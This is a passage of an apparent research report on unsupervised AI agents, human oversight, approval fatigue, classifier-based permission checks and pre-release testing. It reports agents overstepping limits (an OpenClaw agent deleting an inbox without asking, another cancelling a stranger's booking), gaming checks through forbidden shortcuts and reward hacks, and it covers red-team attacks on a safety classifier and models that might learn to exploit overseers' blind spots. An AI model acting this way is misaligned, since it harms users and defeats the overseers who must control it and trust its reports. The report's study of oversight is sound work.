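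Some of the disagreement is probably due to when the data was collected. Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and the AI Agent Index stops a month later. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work among the developers it surveyed rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. It still describes agents at work as mostly monitored, but the survey took place four months before Anthropic changed the default for many Claude Code users.

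The largest source of disagreement between surveys may be whether respondents were asked about a typical agent or the worst one. Pan and colleagues asked each builder about one system, so their results describe typical systems. The Dataiku survey asked CIOs whether they had ever encountered a problem, and two-thirds of them believed their company ran more than 50 agents. Suppose each agent independently has a 3% chance of ever breaking a rule. A company with 50 agents would then have a 78% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.97^50), close to the 79% of CIOs who reported a problem, even though on average 97% of its agents would never break a rule. Similarly, a company whose agents nearly all stop after ten steps may also have one that runs for days.

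## Organisations that run agents unattended on purpose

Monks, an agency owned by the British advertising group S4 Capital, lets coding agents work for 36 to 48 hours with nobody watching, and large projects take several days, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Most of this work is on the agency's own software. Staff write the requirements before a run starts. The agents then divide the work, test their code against the requirements and review one another's work.

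Wesley ter Haar, the agency's chief AI and revenue officer, said the agents worked for those 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes, but Digiday reports no outside check of the code. The requirements could also have been wrong or incomplete, and the agents would not have caught this by checking their work against them. The article does not describe what the agents could access, so the length of the runs is weak evidence of how risky they were.

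Work that used to take Monks two weeks now takes two days, and people in its strategy and creative teams are tempted to let an agent do the job instead of thinking it through themselves. The agency has started to worry about this and is discussing whether to slow them down on purpose.

### Two weeks on a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives a much fuller account of a longer project at Anthropic, where he works on safeguards. In early 2026 he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

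Carlini turned off all requests for permission, but he ran each agent in a container, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, and gave none of them internet access. One agent accidentally killed the process running it, which ended only its own work. Outside a container, the same command could have closed the user's other sessions too.

The two weeks of work were split into nearly 2,000 sessions, because a short script started a new one whenever an agent finished. If all 16 agents ran throughout, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours. A company can therefore run agents unattended for weeks even if no single session lasts a day.

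Carlini had stopped approving commands, but he still supervised the project, and most of his effort went into the tests. He collected existing compiler test suites before the agents started, and added more tests as he saw what went wrong. Near the end, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux operating system, he wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with theirs. Each agent could then look for a different fault.

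The finished compiler can build Linux and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with its optimisations turned off. In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation. Carlini was excited by the result but also uneasy. He used to look for security holes in companies' products, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves.

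Nobody watched every step because doing so would have cost more than running the agents. The 16 agents together cost about $60 an hour. Having a person watch around the clock, at an assumed wage of $75 an hour, would have cost $25,200 over the two weeks, and one person could not have followed all 16 agents anyway.

### A week on a web browser

Cursor, which makes coding tools, ran a larger experiment in January 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak.

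In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says the system needed no intervention once it started, and that the agents made 10 million tool calls in the week. That is nearly 17 a second, too many for people to approve. Cursor's software logged every message, command and output with a timestamp so that staff could replay events. Staff also used AI to search the logs for patterns.

People did most of their work before the run and between earlier attempts. Several ways of organising the agents failed. In one, 20 agents accomplished only as much as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. Lin also traced many faults to poor instructions. When he told the agents to implement the web's technical specifications, they focused on obscure features. When he told them to build the browser from scratch, they still imported some existing code until he listed the libraries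 they were not allowed to use.

Lin originally had one agent check and combine all the others' work, but he removed it because hundreds of agents were left waiting for it. He also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small fault could halt the whole system. He accepted a low, steady error rate instead, and suggests that an agent could clean up the code before release. Gwern's argument about slow human overseers seems to apply to automated ones too. An organisation that replaces a person with a careful automatic check may later be tempted to remove that check because it is also too slow.

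Cursor did not intend anyone to use the browser. Goldman (2026) describes it as buggy and incomplete in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, and quotes a Cursor engineer who would not switch from Chrome to it. A critic writing as embedding-shape objected in *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* that the company had implied success without enough evidence.

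### Long runs in ordinary work

Cursor soon offered a version of this system to paying customers. Its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) lists runs of 25 hours to restructure a login system, 30 hours to build a mobile app and 36 hours to build a chat platform. The agent proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval. Several agents then check one another's work while the user is away, and the user decides afterwards whether to merge the code.

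That last step can be difficult. One customer described a 52-hour run that he did not have to "babysit" and that produced a 151,000-line change. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take him about 300 hours, nearly six times as long as the run. Most people who accept a change that large probably rely on tests and read only parts of it.

Cursor also uses long runs on its own products. One agent wrote 10,000 lines of code that control what sandboxed programs can reach over a network, and the company merged the code after a large test suite found very few problems. In another project, agents spent over three weeks moving part of Cursor's code to a different framework. The migrated code had passed the automatic tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review. By May, agents working on their own isolated machines made more than 30% of the code changes that Cursor merged internally,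 according to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026).

These companies all benefit from success stories. Anthropic and Cursor sell agents, and Monks wants clients to buy marketing that relies on them. Companies also publish successes more readily than failures. Cursor chose its internal examples from tasks whose code it had already merged, which excluded failed runs. If 100 companies tried a run of several days and only ten got anything useful, the public might well hear about those ten and very few of the others.

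Cursor offers one comparison that includes failures. Users in its preview merged changes from long runs about as often as those from other agents, although the long-run changes were much larger. But these users were volunteers who chose their own tasks, and a merged change can still contain mistakes. The published cases show that some sensible organisations leave agents alone for days, but not how many do so or how often it goes badly.

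### Agents that wake up by themselves

Unlike the coding runs, which a person started, an always-on agent starts work by itself, on a schedule or in response to an event. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program first published in November 2025. According to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*, it runs in the background on the user's computer, becomes active at regular intervals, and can read files, send emails and run commands while the user sleeps.

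Some users were delighted. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that he woke to find his agent had done eight hours of work, including drafting three project plans and booking his travel. In *7 AI Tools That Run Your Entire One-Person Business While You Sleep*, published in April, Angel (2026) promoted his own book and a set of tools that "make supervision optional". He said one of the tools had replaced a $20,000 marketing manager.

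Goldman (2026) talked to engineers, executives and consultants in February for the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. The article reports that agents often needed constant monitoring and that some users stayed half-awake to check on them. A data scientist at a large retailer said most business agents "absolutely require a babysitter". Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had to run to her computer to stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her inbox. She had told it to ask first, but it lost that instruction.

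Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, pointed out that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake (0.95^20). A consultant was happy to let an agent arrange his dry cleaning pickup, but not answer customer feedback overnight.

Since then, the largest technology companies have released always-on agents of their own. Dimache (2026), in *Nine agents now work while you sleep*, counted nine by late October, including OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and products from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Many run on the vendor's computers, so they keep working when the user's laptop is closed. Some can spend money. They differ in which actions need approval and how much of their activity the customer can inspect. Developers can also schedule coding agents,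 for example to check a project every morning (*VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away*).

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) attributes the revival to cheaper models with better judgement about when to check in with the user. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one test of long coding tasks. The price is easy to verify, but the claim about judgement comes from a company that sells these agents. Advice to users has changed less. Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight* recommends letting an agent sort emails and draft replies, but still tells readers to approve each reply before it goes out. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that had cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list while testing a flaw in the booking system.

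"Always on" agents are idle most of the time. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who want agents to last for weeks or months, gives the example of an agent that is active 1% of the time, which is about 14 minutes a day. Nobody knows in advance when those minutes will come, so a person would have to be on call for all 24 hours to watch it live. These short runs may therefore be harder to supervise than a two-day coding job with a known start time.

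GenericAgent, an open-source agent from a Chinese research group, shows how an organisation might limit an unattended agent. In one overnight session, nobody had given it a task, and it began work because its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. It checked the computer's network connections and found a stock-trading program using 939 ports at 3 a.m., wrote several small monitoring tools, summarised technology news and corrected inconsistent names among its own files. A policy limited it to inspection, reporting, tool-making and reversible maintenance, and barred it from publishing anything, making payments or making destructive changes to the system.

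The developers picked this session from more than 500 to show the range of what the agent can do, so it is not a typical night. They also argue that tight permissions have a drawback, because an agent that can read only a few files and cannot run code will never learn to do much. The overnight policy was a compromise that gave the agent a lot of freedom to look around but little to do anything the user could not undo in the morning.

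### What replaces a person watching

The organisations in these cases replaced live supervision with some combination of six measures.

| Measure | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | The agent misunderstands the job | Anything the writer forgot to mention |
| Automatic tests | Code crashes, gives wrong results or breaks an old feature | Faults that no test covers, and forbidden shortcuts to a correct result |
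| Review by other agents | One agent's slips, duplicated work, departures from the requirements | Mistakes that the reviewing agents would also make |
| Restricted permissions | Any action outside the limits, whatever the reason for it | Harmful use of a permitted action |
| Spending caps | Endless loops and runs that go on far too long | Cheap mistakes |
| Morning review | Problems that a person can recognise in the results or the log | Problems buried in a large volume of work; it also comes too late for anything irreversible |

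Tests can miss shortcuts that go against a project's purpose. Carlini wanted a compiler built from scratch, but starting Linux on some computers requires a piece of code that the agents could not make small enough. Their compiler calls GCC for that part instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. The compiler would still pass a test of whether Linux starts, so it took a person who knew the project's purpose to object. The browser agents took a similar shortcut by importing libraries.

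Reviewing agents also miss problems. Lin found that agents sometimes wrote code that froze or used up the computer's memory, and that they did not always notice problems a person would have seen. How much agent review adds to testing depends on whether it catches errors that the tests miss. Suppose tests and reviewing agents each catch 80% of errors. If the two miss errors independently, only 4% get through. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get through, as many as with tests alone.

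Permissions avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone recognising a mistake, but software has to enforce them. Yue's instruction to ask before acting was only text in the agent's history, and it stopped working when the agent lost that text. If the email account had required her confirmation for deletions, it would have blocked unconfirmed ones even after the agent lost the instruction.

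Spending caps mainly limit waste. Carlini's script would have started new sessions forever, and Lin reports that agents occasionally ran for far too long. A cap would end such a run, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting an inbox, which costs almost nothing. Some of Monks' clients want broader control through a single register of agents, where they can switch each one off, see what it spends and rate its work.

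A morning review can catch a problem only if the agent has left evidence of it. AgentKit Works' *How do I get an AI agent to run on a schedule* warns that a scheduled agent that cannot find its instructions may improvise, and that the result looks like success. In the comments on Goldman, in *The messy reality of running AI agents*, one user describes a sensible combination in which agents do low-risk tasks alone, stop for approval before they delete or send anything, and leave a log for the morning.

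### Why coding came first

Ter Haar called coding an easy choice because code is precise and follows rules. Coding also suits most of the six measures unusually well. Programmers already write requirements and tests, and the agents building a compiler could also compare their results with an existing compiler's. An agent can work on a separate copy of the code, in a container with no internet access. All the checks can happen before the code affects anybody, and the organisation can discard the copy if the work is bad.

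Few other office jobs have all these advantages. When Monks asks agents for advertising ideas, it can get 50 in ten minutes, but if it wants something bolder, perhaps only five are any good. No test can pick out those five, so the agency relies on experienced people, who sometimes take so long that using agents is not worthwhile.

Monks nevertheless plans to extend this system to social media, where agents will respond to trends, comments and poorly performing posts. A client is due to move its social media work to the system early in 2027. Ter Haar expects audience engagement figures to guide these agents the way requirements guide the coding agents. But the figures arrive only after a post is public, whereas a coding agent can run its tests before release. Engagement can also be high for a bad post, such as a reply that insults a customer.

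## What experiments on human supervisors found

Approval requests, morning reviews and night-shift monitoring protect an organisation only if the person involved notices when something is wrong. Psychologists studied how well people notice such problems long before there were AI agents to supervise.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants and cockpits where engineers had automated most of the work. The engineers often saw operators as unreliable, yet left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it failed.

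Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard too. An operator's skills fade during months of only watching, and they are needed just when the process is behaving strangely. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. A developer woken by an alert at 3 a.m. similarly has to reconstruct nine hours of an agent's work before she can tell what went wrong. Unlike a pilot, she can at least pause the system while she reads.

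Bainbridge also thought monitoring was sometimes impossible in principle. A company may install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how automation affects people's attention. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the people caught. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

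When participants had other tasks besides monitoring an automated routine, the routine's reliability affected how well they caught the malfunctions it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of them than people whose routine varied in reliability. Participants who only had to monitor caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The Uber car in the fatal Tempe crash had been under computer control for about 20 minutes.

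That last result is more encouraging than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, though the sessions were short and failures must have been far more frequent than in a well-run plant. It suggests that monitoring suffers in large part because people have other work to do. This is a problem for supervising agents, since most people start an agent so that they can do something else.

### Finding the error in an agent's work

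*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. The agent shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots, and it pauses for approval before irreversible steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

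In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

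For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited the evidence for its answer, and a checklist listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants used these summaries to judge answers from completed runs. They correctly rejected wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

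The third study compared the ordinary interface with a new one built around the checklist. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The counts in the first two rows below are also calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
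|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. It also made them more confident when they missed errors, possibly because its checklist showed rows of green ticks. The checklist was based on the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

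With so few participants, the true confidence result could be much smaller or larger than the one measured. The failure to catch errors is harder to dismiss, because participants accepted 22 of the 48 wrong answers even though they knew their only job was to judge the answer, had about five minutes for each one and could use the web freely.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding. Its 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained silent defects, meaning faults that produced no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their success varied a lot between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. Because they were so active, an organisation that counted tests run or files opened would conclude that they had supervised well.

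### How developers supervise at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning. They usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait and check the result. When they caught an agent going wrong, some found that correcting it did not work and they had to start again.

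Developers put most of their effort into what happened before and after the agent's run. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes the same pattern. Some developers had the agent interview them about missing details, or gave the same plan to several agents and looked for disagreements.

Afterwards, developers had to review code they had not written, and review it again each time the agent changed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took four shortcuts: treating the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming the output for anything odd, and trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

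Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, and for a small change with good tests they are probably right. Several developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line meant for a larger system. But the shortcuts miss the same errors, and those are the ones that matter in a long run. If an agent departs from its plan in a way that no test covers, a developer who relies on the plan and the tests will not notice.

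The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that longer tasks may need different supervision. Skipping live monitoring matters little for a two-minute job, but a developer who keeps the habit for a two-day job loses any chance to step in.

### Why people approve almost everything

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code, so a person may see the action only when the system asks permission to take it.

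Approval requests are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on auto-approve, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, a few of which also involved auto-approve, the request did not show what the command would do.

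Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, because if only one in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of them. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) may have approved repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust, and a log of approvals can't show which. It is more useful to measure how people respond to dangerous requests.

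In August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

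The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. They were using a practice environment with none of their own files, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, so the result suited its plans. The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

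Even so, real developers could catch four times the testers' 13.6% and still miss nearly half. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

### Nine seconds for each request

Even a supervisor who never got tired could oversee only a limited number of agents. Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, and each asks for permission every three minutes. She would get 400 requests an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each. If a request takes 30 seconds to understand, she can handle 120 an hour. That is enough for six agents, if she does no other work.

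Nine seconds is also an average. If she spends two minutes on one difficult command, another 13 requests arrive.

Waiting to check the agents' work until they finish doesn't solve the problem. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants using the ordinary interface took almost four minutes on average to judge one answer, or about 15 an hour. If each of the 20 agents finished one such task every hour, the supervisor would fall behind, and her judgements would still be unreliable.

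An organisation can hire more supervisors, have the agents ask less often, or, as Anthropic chose to do, let software answer most of the requests. Hiring more supervisors would use up much of the money the agents save.

### Letting a classifier approve

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the edits are easy to undo. A classifier, itself an AI model, checks all other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what was flagged.

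In Anthropic's tests, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that its user had not authorised. The 17% figure is the most relevant, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

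In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The person who gave the instructions has an advantage in judging such cases because she knows what she meant.

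Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request, and recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The classifier could also make the remaining human work easier. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the early error rates of 0.4% and 17% apply. The supervisor of 20 agents, who receives 400 requests an hour, would get a dangerous one about every two and a half hours. If she looked only at the requests the classifier had blocked, she would see about two an hour, roughly one in six of them dangerous, and would have time to read them properly. The classifier would still let a dangerous request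 through about every 15 hours. If she instead answered every request herself and was as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, she would let one through about every three hours.

These figures hold only if the classifier's mistakes are spread across different kinds of action. If it always misses one kind, an agent that frequently takes such actions will go undetected far more often, and the supervisor will have no reason to check.

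### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Starting from Bainbridge, they argue that people who supervise agents get more information than they can process, so they fall back on quick judgements. Because the agent does the work, supervisors practise less and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to judge it. Newcomers may never acquire that knowledge. As agents improve and need help less often, supervisors become less prepared for the rare cases where they have to step in.

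They also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired supervisors approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward models for producing such output, which makes the next supervisor's job harder. A model might even learn which failures people tend to overlook.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas someone using an agent has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They accept that better explanations would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, as the green ticks may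 have done.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Deliberate friction.** The supervisor records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question about what her approval assumes.
- **Better-chosen decisions.** The agent asks only about matters that need human judgement, and presents related actions together.
- **Monitoring of the supervisor.** The organisation checks whether she is approving faster as the work gets harder, or plants known errors to see if she catches them.
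- **Training.** Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Scheduling.** Breaks, rotation and shifts limit how long anyone supervises.
- **Role design.** Supervisors have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving the work.

The last of these would rule out the most common arrangement in software, where the developer who wants the job finished also approves each step. Bainbridge had already suggested that operators keep in practice by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. But she thought it would be a mistake to make a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors could also reduce trust unless the software reveals them immediately afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike tools that make them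 think harder.

Experiments support their claim that people overlook errors while supervising, but their claim that supervising agents erodes skill over time relies mostly on research into other uses of automation and AI, and on people's own accounts. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not measure whether those people became worse at catching mistakes. The developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they struggled with an agent's code may not have lost any skill, since code is harder to read when someone else wrote it.

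Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers, which is some evidence against the idea that oversight simply declines with experience. But an interruption shows only that the user acted, and *Looks Fine to Me* found that busy supervisors can still miss the defect. The usage data also compares different people instead of following the same people over time. Users could well become quicker to stop an agent that is visibly going wrong while getting worse at noticing subtle errors.

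Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose fewer, better-chosen checks as one remedy, so the idea conflicts with their position less than it might seem. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which gives the idea some support. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a reasonable-looking process made people trust wrong answers. Checks at the planning stage therefore need to be combined with some control over the actions that follow, either by software or by a person who sees only a few of them.

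Fewer checks could also bring back Bainbridge's problem. A supervisor who gets two requests an hour has time to think about each one, but she knows less about what the agents have been doing than someone who has been approving their actions all day. Whether she makes better decisions overall depends on how much of that history each request includes.

### An hour in a laboratory and a year at work

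People don't lose professional knowledge in an hour, so laboratory sessions are too short to show whether supervising AI erodes it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an experiment on how to display approval requests, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, fewer than a developer may face in a morning.

Short sessions can make supervisors look worse than they are. Most participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had never used the agent before. Several in the first study expected to learn, with more time, what it was good at and where to look for mistakes. A developer who has used the same agent for six months may know that it handles tests well but tends to make up prices. She also cares about the result, because she will have to fix any damage.

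Experiments can also make supervisors look better than they would be at work. Half of the answers in the third study were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 500 tasks, its supervisor may go for months without seeing one, and she has more reason to check less with each week that passes. The participants also did not have a manager asking for the release or 19 other agents waiting for approval.

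Interviews and usage data cover longer periods, but developers cannot report errors they missed, and interruption counts don't include those errors. A better study would follow the same supervisors for a year, plant a few harmless errors in their agents' work at unpredictable times, and compare how many they caught in the first month and the last. Testing them on similar work without AI would help separate a loss of skill from a loss of attention. A company with several hundred developers could run the study on its own staff.

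## What tests before release measure, and what deployment adds

If people catch few of an agent's errors, an organisation that runs it unsupervised is relying on it to make few serious ones. The main evidence on whether it will comes from tests that developers and outside evaluators run before a model's release.

### How evaluators test an agent

In an ability test, evaluators give the agent a task with a definite end state and check whether the agent reaches it. METR first connects the model to a harness and tries it on a few practice tasks, so that faults in the set-up don't count against the model. It then runs the model about 1,000 times on a larger set of tasks, with a limit on time and on how much text the model can process in each run. Software scores the results. METR also searches the runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent got credit for work it hadn't really done, and people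 rescore those runs.

In a conduct test, evaluators put the agent in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task, and count how often it breaks the rule. For example, they might leave the password to a forbidden system in a file and ask the agent to repair a slow database nearby. Evaluators normally invent the database, the password and the colleague who asks for the repair, so that nothing real can break.

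Pre-release tests overstate ability if agents do worse at real work, and understate risk if agents do more harm there. Either can happen without the other. Vague instructions from a customer, for example, may make an agent fail more often without making it more dangerous. An agent that finds a way around an access restriction may succeed more often and also be more dangerous.

### Longer runs

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, with its warning about figures above 16 hours. The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview at 80%. He also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest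 available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of ability, not from results on tasks of that length.

In November, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

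The growth in time horizons is more certain than their exact length. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its analysis had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human working times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

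Anyone who wants to predict success on much longer tasks needs a model of how success falls with length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), based on METR's data. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of it, however much it has already done. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

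S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

As in METR's curve, t is the task's length in human working time and h is the 50% horizon. If h is five hours, the agent succeeds on about 87% of one-hour tasks (2^(−1/5)) and about 0.1% of 48-hour tasks (2^(−48/5)). An operator who needs 99% success can hand over only tasks that take a human up to about four minutes.

A 48-hour task is more than a week's work for one person, though an agent several times faster might finish it overnight. The predicted chance of success on such a task depends almost entirely on which statistical model one chooses. The table compares Ord's model with METR's curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), with β set to 1 for illustration. The last column uses Ord's model but assumes that the agent finds and fixes four in five of the errors that would have ruined the task.

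| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 1 | Constant rate, four in five errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 83% | 97% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| 24 hours | 4% | 17% | 51% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 9% | 26% |

METR's results do not fit a constant failure rate very well. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at one task would all come out the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6). Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks the agent can do, and rather less about when it will fail by chance. An operator who runs the same kind of job every night can learn after a few attempts whether the agent can do it, but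 one who hands over a new kind of job each time can't.

Tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they get longer, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose again for tasks longer than 30 minutes.

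The constant-rate model also fails when an agent tests and repairs its own work, because an error no longer always ruins the task. In the table's last column, repairs cut the failure rate to a fifth and lengthen the half-life from 5 hours to 25. METR's figures already include some of this benefit, since agents in its tests can run and fix their code. But an organisation can add more checks, as Carlini did with his compiler tests.

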